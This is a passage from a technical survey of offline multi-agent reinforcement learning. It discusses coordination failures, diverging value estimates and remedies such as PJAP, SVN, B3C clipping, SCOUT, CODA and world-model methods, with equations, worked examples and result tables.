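where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of agent $y$'s recorded actions. It enters because the average of $a_y^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance. With the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ filled in, this gradient is zero when agent $x$'s action is

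$$\theta_x = \frac{5\,\bar a_y}{2+8\,(\bar a_y^2+\sigma_y^2)},$$

and training settles there.

By symmetry, the same formula holds for agent $y$. If the data are centred on the best joint action, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the data | Learned action of each agent | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The average record is optimal in all three rows, yet the result gets worse as the data become more varied. The term $-B(a_xa_y)^2$ penalises large actions when the teammate's action is also large. With varied data, each agent chooses smaller actions to guard against extreme actions that its teammate no longer takes.

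Data centred on zero always lead to $(0,0)$ and a reward of 0, however many or varied they are. Tilbury and colleagues derive a condition for datasets that do lead to the optimum. For these values of $A$, $B$ and $C$, the mean must be between 0.41 and 0.61 in absolute value, and the standard deviation at most about 0.10. Variety helps a critic because it leaves fewer joint actions without evidence, but here it harms the policy update.

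### Sampling records near the current policy

Replacing the teammates' recorded actions with their current ones in the update would give the true gradient in these games. But with a learned critic, this brings back extrapolation error, which is why CFCQL keeps the recorded actions.

Tilbury and colleagues propose a compromise called *proximal joint-action prioritisation* (PJAP). It keeps the teammates' recorded actions but more often samples records that resemble the team's current behaviour. The priority of a recorded trajectory $\tau$ is

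$$\max\big[e^{-c\,d(\tau)^2},\;\epsilon\big],$$

where $d(\tau)$ is the distance between the recorded joint actions and the current policies' actions. The constant $c$ sets how fast the priority falls with distance. With $c=1$, a record at distance 0.5 has a priority of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a priority of 0.02. The small minimum $\epsilon$ keeps distant records from disappearing altogether.

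If the agents in the sign-agreement game are at $(0.5,0.5)$, PJAP mostly samples records in which both actions are positive. The mean of each agent's sampled actions is then positive, so both agents move in the right direction. In Twin Peaks, MADDPG with PJAP found the optimum for every spread of data around it that Tilbury and colleagues tried. PJAP's success depends on the log having records near the team's policy throughout training.

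They also tested PJAP on HalfCheetah with two agents, using MADDPG with a CQL penalty on two datasets and ten random seeds. Here the distance is the average absolute difference between recorded and current actions over a trajectory. They report that PJAP improved coordination and that the sampled actions were closer to the current policy. The sampling rule is designed to reduce this distance, so only the returns are evidence of better coordination.

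The distance measure is harder to choose in such tasks, because averaging over a whole trajectory can give high priority to a record that differs from current behaviour at the one moment when coordination matters. PJAP also updates only some priorities at each step, since recomputing them all would take too long, so some are out of date.

### Where BRUD updates are in use

Tilbury and colleagues list MADDPG, CFCQL and the version of OMAR with a central critic among the methods that use BRUD updates, and Hedman and colleagues add multi-agent soft actor-critic. CFCQL uses BRUD updates only for continuous actions. SPaCQL keeps CFCQL's policy update, so it has the same weakness.

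It is unclear how often the weakness matters outside these games. Tilbury and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions have limited generality because the games have two agents, no states and a known reward. In a real warehouse, the state often breaks the tie between solutions. If the robot nearer the aisle always goes first, and each robot can see which one is nearer, even separate cloning can learn the rule.

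CFCQL's results also show that outdated teammates can be the smaller problem. On random data from HalfCheetah, where recorded and learned behaviour should differ most, CFCQL still did better with recorded teammates than with current ones. The update can fail even with perfect values, as the games show, but with a learned critic, staying close to the data may still be worth that risk.

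## Value estimates that diverge even on expert data

The agents in the two small games knew every reward and still failed. When agents must learn a critic, its value estimates can also grow without limit, even on data that shows only expert behaviour. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three kinds of critic on expert data from the robot Ant, with its joints divided between two agents. The values settled at bounded levels with a separate critic for each agent and with VDN, which sums the agents' values. With a mixing network like QMIX's, they grew exponentially across random seeds, and the critic's loss rose by several orders of magnitude.

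Many offline methods sum the agents' individual values instead of using a mixing network. Lee and colleagues show a drawback of this by repeating the two-room game of Rashid and colleagues offline, with every joint action equally common in the data. VDN, which uses a sum, again chose the safe room, while the mixing network again found the better one. No joint action was missing, so neither more data nor a penalty on unseen actions would have helped. Lee and colleagues call the better room's rewards non-monotonic, but either agent raises the reward by switching from A to B, whatever the other does. The rewards are therefore monotonic but non-additive, so a monotonic mixing network can represent them.

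### How the values feed on themselves

A mixing network couples the agents' errors. Its *Jacobian* $J_s$ measures how much the team's value changes when each agent's value changes slightly. If one agent's value is 1 too high and its entry in the Jacobian is 3, the team's value is about 3 too high. In VDN every entry is 1, but a mixing network learns entries that vary with the state.

The team's value also appears in the target, multiplied by $\gamma$. Lee and colleagues approximate a training step of size $\alpha_Q$ by

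$$Q_{tot} \leftarrow Q_{tot} - 2\alpha_Q\,(I-\gamma J_s)\,(Q_{tot}-\bar Q_{tot}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar Q_{tot}$ comes from the copy of the critic that supplies the targets. They conclude that differences grow instead of shrinking once $\gamma\|J_s\| > 1$. The norm $\|J_s\|$ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch an input. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a norm of slightly more than 1.01 is enough.

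The actors then amplify the growth in value estimates. Each actor maximises the critic's value minus a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. If all values become 1,000 times as large, their contribution to the actor's gradient grows by the same factor, while the penalty's contribution stays the same. The penalty soon has almost no influence, and the actors move towards less familiar actions. The next targets are computed using those actions, so the critic has to extrapolate further. In the Ant experiment, the size of the actor's loss and the total gradient rose sharply along with the values.

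The condition on the norm cannot fully explain the divergence, because VDN also violates it yet was stable on the same Ant data. With two agents, VDN's Jacobian is $(1,1)$, whose norm is about 1.41, so by this condition VDN should diverge at any discount factor above 0.71.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, derive a more precise condition for single agents. One network computes both the prediction and the target, so a training step moves both. Let $x$ be a recorded state and action, and $x^*$ the next state with the action that the target uses there. Let $k(x,x)$ measure how much a step on $x$ changes the value at $x$, and $k(x^*,x)$ how much the same step changes the value at $x^*$. With one record, the values diverge if

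$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x).$$

Suppose a step raises the prediction by 1 and the value at $x^*$ by 1.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target rises by about 1.19, so the gap between target and prediction grows by 0.19 instead of narrowing. For many records, the differences $\gamma k(x^*,x)-k(x,x)$ form a matrix, and the values diverge exactly when it has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

In one run with plain gradient descent, Yue and colleagues used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the value estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step. They also found that the policy's actions moved to the edge of the allowed range as the values diverged. An ordinary network is almost linear far from its training data, so a small change near the data can cause a large change at the edge. In a two-dimensional example, raising the value at one point raised the value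 at a distant point by about 4.5 times as much. This helps explain why expert data do not prevent divergence, since they establish the values of good actions but contain little evidence about actions at the edge of the range.

### Scale-invariant value normalisation

Lee and colleagues first changed only the actor's objective, dividing the value term by its average absolute size in the mini-batch, as TD3+BC already does. The values then grew more slowly but did not stop growing. Their full remedy, *scale-invariant value normalisation* (SVN), also rescales the critic's loss. For each mini-batch it computes the mean $\mu$ of the team's values and their average absolute distance $\sigma$ from that mean. Treating both as constants, it minimises

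$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{Q_{tot}-\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{tot}-y)^2\big].$$

If $\mu$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 5, a prediction of 110 and a target of 112 normalise to 2 and 2.4, and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.16. The mean cancels, so the squared error is only divided by $\sigma^2 = 25$.

Dividing a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, so SVN keeps the solution that the Bellman update aims for. Lee and colleagues also claim that it restores *contraction*, meaning that updates shrink errors again. This does not follow, because dividing the loss only shortens the training step. In their own linear model, take a direction in which $\gamma J_s$ stretches errors by 1.2. One step multiplies the error there by

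$$1-2\alpha_Q(1-1.2) = 1+0.4\,\alpha_Q,$$

which is greater than 1 for any positive step size. At $\alpha_Q = 0.1$ the error doubles in about 18 steps. With $\sigma = 10$ the steps are 100 times smaller and doubling takes about 1,700 of them, but the error still grows. If $\sigma$ is below 1, SVN makes the steps larger.

SVN can still slow the growth because $\sigma$ changes during training. If the spread of the values increases in proportion to the error, each increase shortens the next step. The error then grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of exponentially. In the example above, if the spread starts at 1, the error grows by a factor of about $10^{17}$ over 1,000 ordinary steps and about 9 over 1,000 normalised steps. The error with normalisation would look flat on a plot that covers several orders of magnitude.

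Adam, the usual optimiser in practice, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor in the loss. Yue and colleagues prove that their condition for divergence is the same under Adam, although the values then grow polynomially. Their analysis omits the slowly updated target networks used in the Ant experiments, so it doesn't prove that SVN must eventually fail there.

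SVN worked on the Ant task. The values stayed level throughout training, and the returns over eight random seeds were comparable to those in the expert data. *A Lazy, Borrowed Recipe*, a blog post about the research, makes only a modest claim for the normalisation and argues that the field had lacked a diagnosis.

Yue and colleagues use *layer normalisation*, which acts on the cause more directly. It rescales the signals inside the network, which weakens the link between recorded actions and distant ones and so lowers the eigenvalue. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the records from nine single-agent tasks, layer normalisation raised CQL's total score from 50 to 300. But Lee and colleagues already use it in every critic layer, and their mixing network, which combines those layers' outputs, still diverged.

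### Two ways to turn values into policies

The actor's part in the loop depends on the rule for policy extraction. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) is the weighted imitation that implicit Q-learning uses, applied here to each agent's recorded actions with weights $\exp\big((Q_i-V_i)/\eta\big)$. A *behaviour-regularised policy gradient* follows the critic's slope and adds a penalty for leaving the data. With a squared penalty, as in TD3+BC, each agent maximises

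$$\mathbb{E}_{(o^i,a^i)\sim D}\Big[Q_i\big(o^i,\pi^i(o^i)\big)-\alpha\big(\pi^i(o^i)-a^i\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose an agent's recorded actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and average 0, and the critic's value rises by 2 for each unit of action. At $\alpha = 1$, the gradient rule gives an action of 1, twice the upper limit of the recorded actions. Under AWR, the average action can't exceed 0.5, however steep the critic is. If the critic's values were ten times as large, the gradient rule would give 10, or the upper limit of the allowed range if that is lower.

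This freedom usually helps a single agent. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared extraction rules in 15,488 runs. The gradient rule matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with varied, exploratory data, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99 with the same kind of critic. AWR also overfitted when its weights were very uneven. At $\eta = 1$, for example, a record with an advantage of 10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an advantage of 2.

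Lee and colleagues found the reverse in teams. AWR was more reliable, while the gradient rule sometimes did well on expert data but often lost performance sharply. They attribute this to small departures by several agents that combine into joint actions absent from the data. AWR doesn't rule out such joint actions. In the game whose records contain only AB and BA, it keeps each agent within its own recorded actions, but the team still produces AA and BB.

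### What mattered most in 16,384 runs

SVN let Lee and colleagues compare mixing networks with other designs. They tested four ways to build the team's value: a central critic, a mixing network, VDN's sum and separate critics. They combined each with three value-learning rules: the ordinary target, which uses the new policy's actions; SARSA, which uses the recorded next action instead; and implicit Q-learning. Each combination used either AWR or the gradient rule.

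The tasks were Spread and three MuJoCo robots, with four datasets per task, four strengths of policy extraction and eight random seeds. The ordinary target and SARSA had 4,096 runs each. Implicit Q-learning had 8,192 because it was run at two expectile levels.

Mixing came first or second in 17 of 24 configurations. The total of 24 is consistent with four tasks, three value-learning rules and two extraction rules, with four decompositions compared in each configuration. If so, a method no better than the others would finish in the top two about 12 times. Central critics did well in some configurations but less consistently than mixing, and VDN's scores levelled off below the best.

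The value-learning rule mattered least, with SARSA and implicit Q-learning slightly ahead of the ordinary target. Protection against overestimated values may still matter, because the comparison left out explicit penalties like those in CQL and CFCQL. It also reported the best scores from the sweep, which do not show how often a rule fails at other settings. In addition, AWR keeps the new policy close to the recorded actions, so even the ordinary target contains fewer unfamiliar actions.

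Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks have frequent rewards and fairly weak interactions between agents. The ranking may therefore differ where coordination is harder. All the decompositions performed similarly in the original StarCraft challenge, but mixing did best in the newer, more random version. Replacing OMIGA's sum with a mixing network improved its results on medium StarCraft data and left them about the same on good data.

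### Clipping the critic at the best recorded return

B3C, the method of Kim and Sycara, uses the gradient rule that did poorly in those runs, but it puts a ceiling on the values in the target:

$$y = r+\gamma\,\min\big[Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{a}'),\,R^*\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}'$ comes from the current policies, and $R^*$ is the highest return of any recorded episode, sometimes multiplied by a constant. Unlike SVN, this cap prevents unlimited upward growth, because no target can exceed the largest reward plus $\gamma R^*$.

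The ceiling is often loose because $R^*$ sums rewards without discounting, whereas the critic predicts a discounted return. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, $R^*$ is 1,000, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ no true value exceeds 100. A loose ceiling leaves room for policies that do better than the best recorded episode, but it also means that clipping can stop value estimates from diverging and still leave the critic ranking actions wrongly. With negative rewards, the ceiling can be too low. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the best episode took 20 steps, $R^*$ is −20, although the true value one step before the end is −1.

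Without clipping, the targets diverged in some of Kim and Sycara's runs, and returns fell when this happened. In predator-prey with three, six and nine agents, the targets diverged faster in larger teams. The table below compares average returns with and without clipping. Both versions combine the agents' values with a non-linear mixing network and include an imitation term.

| Robot | Data | Dataset average | Best record | Without clipping | With clipping |
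|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Expert | 2,055 | 2,124 | 2,153 | 2,163 |
| | Medium-expert | 1,737 | 2,124 | 931 | 2,078 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 2,785 | 3,866 | 1,043 | 5,404 |
| | Medium | 1,416 | 2,114 | 4,668 | 4,757 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 746 | 2,801 | 143 | 737 |
| | Medium-expert | 1,191 | 3,763 | 3,502 | 3,328 |

The first row appears to use the same expert data on which the mixing network of Lee and colleagues diverged, since the best returns match. Here a mixing network scored above the best record even without clipping, so divergence on these data is not inevitable. Kim and Sycara rescale the actor's value term and use smaller networks with a different mixing design, but no experiment tests which of these differences matters.

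The HalfCheetah scores are also evidence against a general preference for AWR. B3C's average return exceeded the best return in the data on all four HalfCheetah datasets, so a team of agents can do better by departing from the data when something limits the critic's value estimates.

Even with clipping, B3C needs tuning. Kim and Sycara set the weight on the critic's value from 0.25 to 16 across the MuJoCo datasets. In the particle environments, they chose separate settings for each of the five seeds, which someone with only logged data could not do by checking returns. In some cases, B3C also fell well short of the average return in its data. On a mixture of expert and medium data from a HalfCheetah task with limited observations, it returned 1,103, compared with a dataset average of 2,486.

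Lee and colleagues keep QMIX's monotonic mixing condition, but Kim and Sycara got better results after removing it. Without the condition, the individual-global-max property no longer holds. The agents can still act separately because trained actors choose their actions, but an action that scores higher under one agent's critic may now lower the team's value.

### Applying values only at test time

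A later method goes back to a plain sum and avoids training an actor to maximise it. Lee, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow*, call it SCOUT. Each agent first learns a generative model of its own recorded actions. When the agent has to act, it draws ten candidates from this model and moves them a few steps towards higher values. It then takes the candidate with the highest value. Leaving aside a term that keeps the candidates apart, each step is roughly

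$$a^i \leftarrow a^i+\epsilon\,\nabla_{a^i}Q_i(o^i,a^i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. Park and colleagues had earlier used a similar adjustment for single agents. The number of steps takes over the role of the imitation penalty, and users can change it without retraining. With zero steps, the agent picks the best of ten actions that resemble the recorded ones. The critic is not completely shielded from unfamiliar actions, however, because its training targets can also use candidates moved in this way.

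SCOUT's average normalised score on 12 MuJoCo datasets was 82.1, compared with 76.4 for MAC-Flow, an earlier method that uses the critic while training its policies. Two Hopper datasets account for about 95% of that difference. On four StarCraft maps, SCOUT's average return was 16.1, compared with 15.2 for DoF and 13.2 for imitation with the same type of generative model.

Many tasks needed little movement of actions at test time. Lee, Xu and Zhang selected zero test-time steps for 8 of the 24 datasets, including all four Ant datasets. One of the two Hopper datasets behind the higher average was among the eight, so its gain did not come from moving actions at test time. Taking ten steps lowered performance in some cases, which they attribute to the critic becoming less accurate further from the data.

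Their theorem does not capture this danger. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the team's policy after the steps, and let $\pi^*_i$ choose agent $i$'s actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_i/\alpha)$. Measured by the critic's value plus an entropy bonus, the team falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$\alpha\,KL\Big(\tilde\pi\,\Big\|\,\prod_i\pi^*_i\Big)+4\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the team's value and the sum of the agents' values. Under ideal conditions, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. But $\pi^*_i$ depends only on the critic and not on the recorded behaviour. If the critic overrates an unfamiliar action, more steps bring the team closer to choosing it, and the bound improves while the true return may fall.

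The second term reflects the error that remains even with the closest sum. In the second room of the two-room game, that error is 1.5 in every cell, so $4\delta$ is 6, while the highest reward is 8. SCOUT's agents also choose independently once they have their observations. If the log contains AB and BA equally often and both earn the same reward, a summed critic gives neither agent a reason to prefer A or B, and nothing coordinates their choices at test time.

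## Training on experience generated by a learned model

SCOUT's agents choose their actions separately at test time, and BRUD updates adapt each agent to its teammates' logged behaviour, which those teammates no longer follow. In both cases, the agents train without seeing what their current policies do together. Online learners find this out by acting, and offline learners can try to learn it from a model that generates new experience.

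CODA, Hedman and colleagues' method, generates short stretches of team behaviour that resemble both the log and the current policies. World models instead predict the next state and reward for any joint action the agents choose, including ones that the log doesn't contain.

### Guiding a diffusion model towards the current team

CODA's diffusion model represents a trajectory $\tau$, 20 time steps long in the MuJoCo tasks, as a single vector containing every agent's observations and actions, along with the states and rewards. It learns to recover recorded trajectories from copies with different amounts of random noise added. This gives an estimate of the *score*, $\nabla\log p(\tau;\sigma)$, the direction in which a small change makes a trajectory with noise level $\sigma$ more probable. To generate a new trajectory, CODA starts from pure noise and follows the score over 40 denoising steps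 as the noise level falls.

Without further guidance, the results resemble the log. CODA needs trajectories that the current policies $\boldsymbol\pi$ would produce. The environment responds to actions in the same way whoever takes them, so the two distributions differ only in the action probabilities:

$$p_{\boldsymbol\pi}(\tau) = p_{\boldsymbol\beta}(\tau)\prod_t\frac{\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t)}{\boldsymbol\beta(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t)}$$

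Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla\log p_{\boldsymbol\pi}(\tau) = \nabla\log p_{\boldsymbol\beta}(\tau) + \sum_t\big(\nabla\log\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t) - \nabla\log\boldsymbol\beta(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t)\big).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the current policies supply the second. The third requires the behaviour policy $\boldsymbol\beta$, which is usually unknown. Hedman and colleagues drop it, as earlier single-agent work did, and use the *guided score*

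$$\nabla\log p_{\boldsymbol\beta}(\tau;\sigma) + \lambda\sum_t\nabla_{\mathbf a_t}\log\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. The gradient in the second term changes only the actions, because pushing the states directly could make them unrealistic.

The dropped term has a minus sign, so it would push samples away from actions that are common in the log. Without it, the samples approximately follow a distribution proportional to $p_{\boldsymbol\beta}(\tau)\prod_t\boldsymbol\pi(\mathbf a_t|\mathbf o_t)^\lambda$. Suppose an agent's recorded actions are normally distributed around 0 and its current policy's actions around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The full formula would generate actions around 2, while the guided score gives an average of 1 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.5 at $\lambda=3$, between the recorded and current averages. A trajectory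 with zero probability under the log still has zero probability after guidance, however likely it is under the current policies.

In the narrow aisle, this restriction helps the robots settle who goes first, but it hides how often both would drive in. Suppose the log contains "robot 1 drives in, robot 2 waits" and the reverse equally often, and that under the current policies robot 1 drives in 90% of the time and robot 2 60%. With $\lambda=1$ and a perfect diffusion model, robot 1 goes first in 86% of the generated records, so a learner that imitates them teaches robot 2 to wait. But the current policies would send both robots in at once 54% of the time, and the generated records never include this case.

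### Why coverage does not cure coordination failure

Hedman and colleagues argue that an update can be wrong even when the log contains every trajectory the current policies would produce. The learner samples those trajectories in proportion to how often the old team produced them, so each agent still responds to the old team's average behaviour. The argument applies to BRUD updates, whether or not the critic has errors.

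With full coverage, reweighting the records by the ratio in the first formula above would correct the update, but the weights soon become extreme over whole trajectories. If two agents are each 1.2 times as likely as before to take each of their actions in a 20-step trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight of about 1,470. CODA avoids these weights by generating new samples, but the distribution it samples from only approximates current behaviour.

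Hedman and colleagues tested CODA on the single-step games of Tilbury and colleagues. In the sign-agreement game, where the reward is $a_xa_y$, agents at $(0.5,0.5)$ get the correct gradient if the generated actions also average 0.5. The policies here are simple enough that the diffusion model takes them as an extra input instead of using the guided score. The researchers compared CODA with MADDPG trained on the original data, data from unguided diffusion, and data from a diffusion model steered towards high rewards.

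CODA reached the optimum in both the sign-agreement game and Twin Peaks. In Twin Peaks, all three alternatives ended near $(0,0)$. In the sign-agreement game, steering towards high rewards appeared to work only because one agent soon hit the limit of its action range and stayed there while the other kept moving. The plots have no error bars, on the grounds that a deterministic policy always earns the same reward in these games. Training still involves random samples, so the plots don't show how reliably CODA finds the optimum.

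### Better guidance, mixed returns

The MuJoCo results are much less clear. Hedman and colleagues added CODA's trajectories to the data for MADDPG with an imitation term. The table shows average returns and standard errors over 16 seeds, with ten test episodes per seed:

| Task | Data | Original data only | With unguided diffusion | With CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | Medium | 4,516 ± 9 | 4,554 ± 10 | 4,530 ± 9 |
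| | Poor | −65 ± 107 | 2,714 ± 93 | 716 ± 197 |
| Ant, 4 agents | Replay | 1,858 ± 60 | 1,742 ± 89 | 1,876 ± 81 |

CODA's strongest reported gains are on two other HalfCheetah datasets, Replay and Good. On Good, however, the returns of all three methods are between 7,186 and 7,208, with standard errors above 20. On Replay, the best two methods are 70 points apart, with standard errors of 73 and 80. The one large difference is on poor data, where returns were about 2,000 points lower with guidance towards the current policies than with unguided diffusion.

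Hedman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on poor data soon moves beyond the logged behaviour, so CODA can't generate realistic examples of the policy's new behaviour, while unguided diffusion still adds variety. They confirmed that guidance makes the generated actions more likely under the current policies, until $\lambda$ is so large that the actions overshoot. More accurate imitation of current behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a higher return. They also tuned $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 10 for performance in each environment, which requires a simulator.

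CODA does not estimate its own uncertainty or penalise doubtful trajectories. Its only protection is that its samples stay close to the logged data.

### Agreeing on a strategy and fine-tuning it

*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) divides coordination into two problems. In *strategy agreement*, all agents must choose the same team plan when several are good. In *strategy fine-tuning*, they must adjust their behaviour to one another so that the chosen plan works well. In the aisle, the robots must first agree on who goes first, and the second robot must then time its approach so that it neither blocks the first nor arrives late.

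MOMA-PPO trains a world model on the logged data and then lets the agents act in it. It uses a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that learns from experience generated by the current policies. If one agent starts to favour a plan, its teammates encounter that change in the next batch of generated experience.

To test whether agents can agree on a strategy, Barde and colleagues used a game in which two agents earn 1 for choosing the same direction and 0 otherwise. All four pairs of choices occur in the data, so a critic can learn every reward exactly. Cloning each agent separately scored 1 when both recorded agents went right 75% of the time, 0.55 when they chose at random, and 0 when one usually went left and the other right. A multi-agent version of implicit Q-learning also scored 0 on the last dataset, because it restricts agents to recorded behaviour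 and so they kept choosing opposite directions. MOMA-PPO scored 1 on all three datasets over ten seeds.

A harder test used a two-joint robot arm, with data from teams that bend it clockwise and teams that bend it counterclockwise. When both agents saw everything, separate cloning scored 102, close to MOMA-PPO's 107, probably because the arm's current bend shows which plan to follow. When only one agent could see the target, cloning fell to 84 and MOMA-PPO scored 100.

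For fine-tuning, they divided the robot Ant among four agents. Under partial observation, each agent sees only its own leg, and one agent also sees the torso. The table gives normalised scores over three seeds. The last column replaces the learned model with the true simulator:

| Observation | Data | Best method without a model | MOMA-PPO | MOMA-PPO in the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 31 | 52 | 117 |
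| | Medium | 110 | 129 | 168 |
| | Full-replay | 133 | 142 | 166 |
| | Expert | 126 | 149 | 171 |
| Partial | Random | 31 | 42 | 47 |
| | Medium | 22 | 54 | 81 |
| | Full-replay | 21 | 46 | 84 |
| | Expert | 16 | 18 | 43 |

MOMA-PPO scores highest throughout, but by only 2 points on partially observed expert data. The recorded expert averaged 117, but it was a single policy that saw the whole robot, so four agents with partial views can't simply copy it. They need to learn to steer together, and expert data contain few examples of a robot heading the wrong way. Random data gave a better result (42) than expert data (18).

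Barde and colleagues also continued training multi-agent implicit Q-learning with experience from the true simulator, but its scores did not consistently improve. When they combined this learner with their world model, training became unstable and the losses exploded. They suspect that methods designed for a fixed dataset work poorly when the data change along with the policies.

### How a team exploits a wrong prediction

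A world model extrapolates as a critic does. Suppose in every record where a robot drives into the aisle, it delivers a parcel and the team earns 1. A model trained on these records may predict a reward of 2 when both robots drive in, although in reality they block each other and earn 0. Agents trained in the model will learn to drive in together. This over-optimises the model's predictions, because the agents' generated return rises from 1 to 2 while their true return falls from 1 to 0.

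When a learned model's mistake makes a bad plan look good, generating more experience from the model makes the plan look better supported, because each new trajectory repeats the mistake. Errors also build up along each trajectory, because the model makes each new prediction from the state it predicted last.

MOMA-PPO measures uncertainty through disagreement, as SPaCQL does with critics. Barde and colleagues train seven models and keep the five most accurate ones. They calculate the variance of the predicted rewards, $\epsilon_r$, and a combined measure of disagreement about the next state and reward, $\epsilon_g$. The agents then learn from the penalised reward

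$$\tilde r = \bar r - \lambda_r\epsilon_r - \lambda_g\epsilon_g,$$

where $\bar r$ is the models' average prediction. If the five models predict rewards of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2 for both robots driving in, the average and the variance are both 1.2. With $\lambda_r=1$ and the other penalty left out, the reward becomes 0, and the robots do better by taking turns. If all five predict 2, the variance is 0 and the false reward remains.

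The method places three further limits on the generated experience. Each trajectory starts from a recorded state and has a maximum length, and it ends early if $\epsilon_g$ passes a threshold. A learned value then replaces the rewards that would have followed, so stopping early does not in itself penalise the agents. The method also clips predicted states and rewards to the range found in the log. Barde and colleagues acknowledge that these limits can prevent agents from discovering goals far from the recorded states.

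### Sampling doubtful predictions less often

*Puzzle it Out* (Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOGO, a local-to-global model designed to make smaller prediction errors. LOGO first predicts each agent's next observation, which is easier than predicting the whole state, and then combines these predictions into the next state and the reward. An additional network predicts the next state directly, and the distance $u$ between the two predicted states is used to measure uncertainty. This requires one extra network instead of an ensemble, and generating trajectories took about a quarter of the time or less.

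LOGO leaves the predicted rewards unchanged and samples doubtful records less often. A generated record's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\min[\max(c-u,\,0),\,c]\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $c=2$, a record with $u=0.5$ is about 4.5 times as likely to enter training as one with $u=2$. A record with $u=10$ has the same weight as one with $u=2$, so even very doubtful records stay in use, with their full predicted reward. Sijia Li and colleagues prefer this to a penalty because a penalty makes matters worse when the model already underestimates the reward. Their policies have further protection from MACQL's penalty on the critic and from an imitation term.

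LOGO had the highest mean on 28 of 32 StarCraft and MuJoCo datasets in a comparison that did not include MOMA-PPO, though many of the confidence intervals overlap with those of the next best method. Adding experience from a poor model can lower returns. On expert data from 6h_vs_8z, MACQL returned 16.8 alone and 15.6 with added experience from MAMBA, a world model designed for online learning. The intervals for these two results overlap, but LOGO's 19.1 is clearly higher than both.

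Accurate predictions of the next reward explain only part of LOGO's result. Its prediction error was about 26 times smaller than that of MOReL, an older offline method, but with ten-step trajectories LOGO's return was 18.5 and MOReL's was 18.0, a difference within the margin of error. LOGO's lead over the best alternative grew to about 1 point at 15 and 20 steps.

Sijia Li and colleagues also bound the error of the learned Q-function, but the bound includes $\gamma$ times the Q-function's own largest error. Solving for this error multiplies the model's contribution by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. The sampling weights don't appear in the bound, so it is no evidence that they help.

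### A Bayesian model without the full state

MOMA-PPO and LOGO train their models on the global state, which many logs don't include. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer a substitute for it from the agents' past observations and actions. They then train an ensemble of seven models and treat the best five as samples from a *posterior*, the range of models that remain plausible given the data.

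*Multi-agent posterior information loss* (MPIL) measures the models' reliability as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment's outcomes and the models' predictions on recorded states and joint actions. Computing MPIL requires knowing the true environment, but it differs from the ordinary prediction loss only by a constant, so the learner can measure how much it changes. Training starts with part of the log, adds more in stages, and stops when the loss on held-out data hardly changes. A model whose error is large but no longer shrinking can therefore pass this test.

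Xiong and colleagues prove that the *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the learned policy's true return, satisfies

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\left(-\frac{C\cdot\text{MPIL}}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy or the learned one visits any state and joint action more often than that pair appears in the data. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound exceeds $R_{\max}$, and is therefore uninformative, once $C\cdot\text{MPIL}$ is above about 0.003. If the learned policy sends both robots into the aisle, $C$ is infinite. Exploitation happens mostly where there are no records, and MPIL does not measure the model there.

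The policy objective contains no uncertainty penalty either. Each generated trajectory comes from one randomly chosen model, and the agents maximise the average return. In the example with predictions of 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 1.2. The robots would therefore drive in together, because they earn only 1 by taking turns. The practical settings are more cautious than the objective, since they limit generated trajectories to a single step and list a conservative loss with a weight of 5.

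Xiong and colleagues compared their method with cloning, OMAR and MOMA-PPO on 12 partially observed MuJoCo datasets, with five seeds each. It scored highest on eight and second-highest on the rest. These are some of the normalised scores:

| Robot | Data | Cloning | MOMA-PPO | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | 3.2 | 17.0 | 31.2 |
| | Expert | 37.4 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 2.3 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
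| | Full-replay | 25.9 | 50.1 | 43.3 |
| | Expert | 5.6 | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| Walker | Full-replay | 22.5 | 26.5 | 63.6 |
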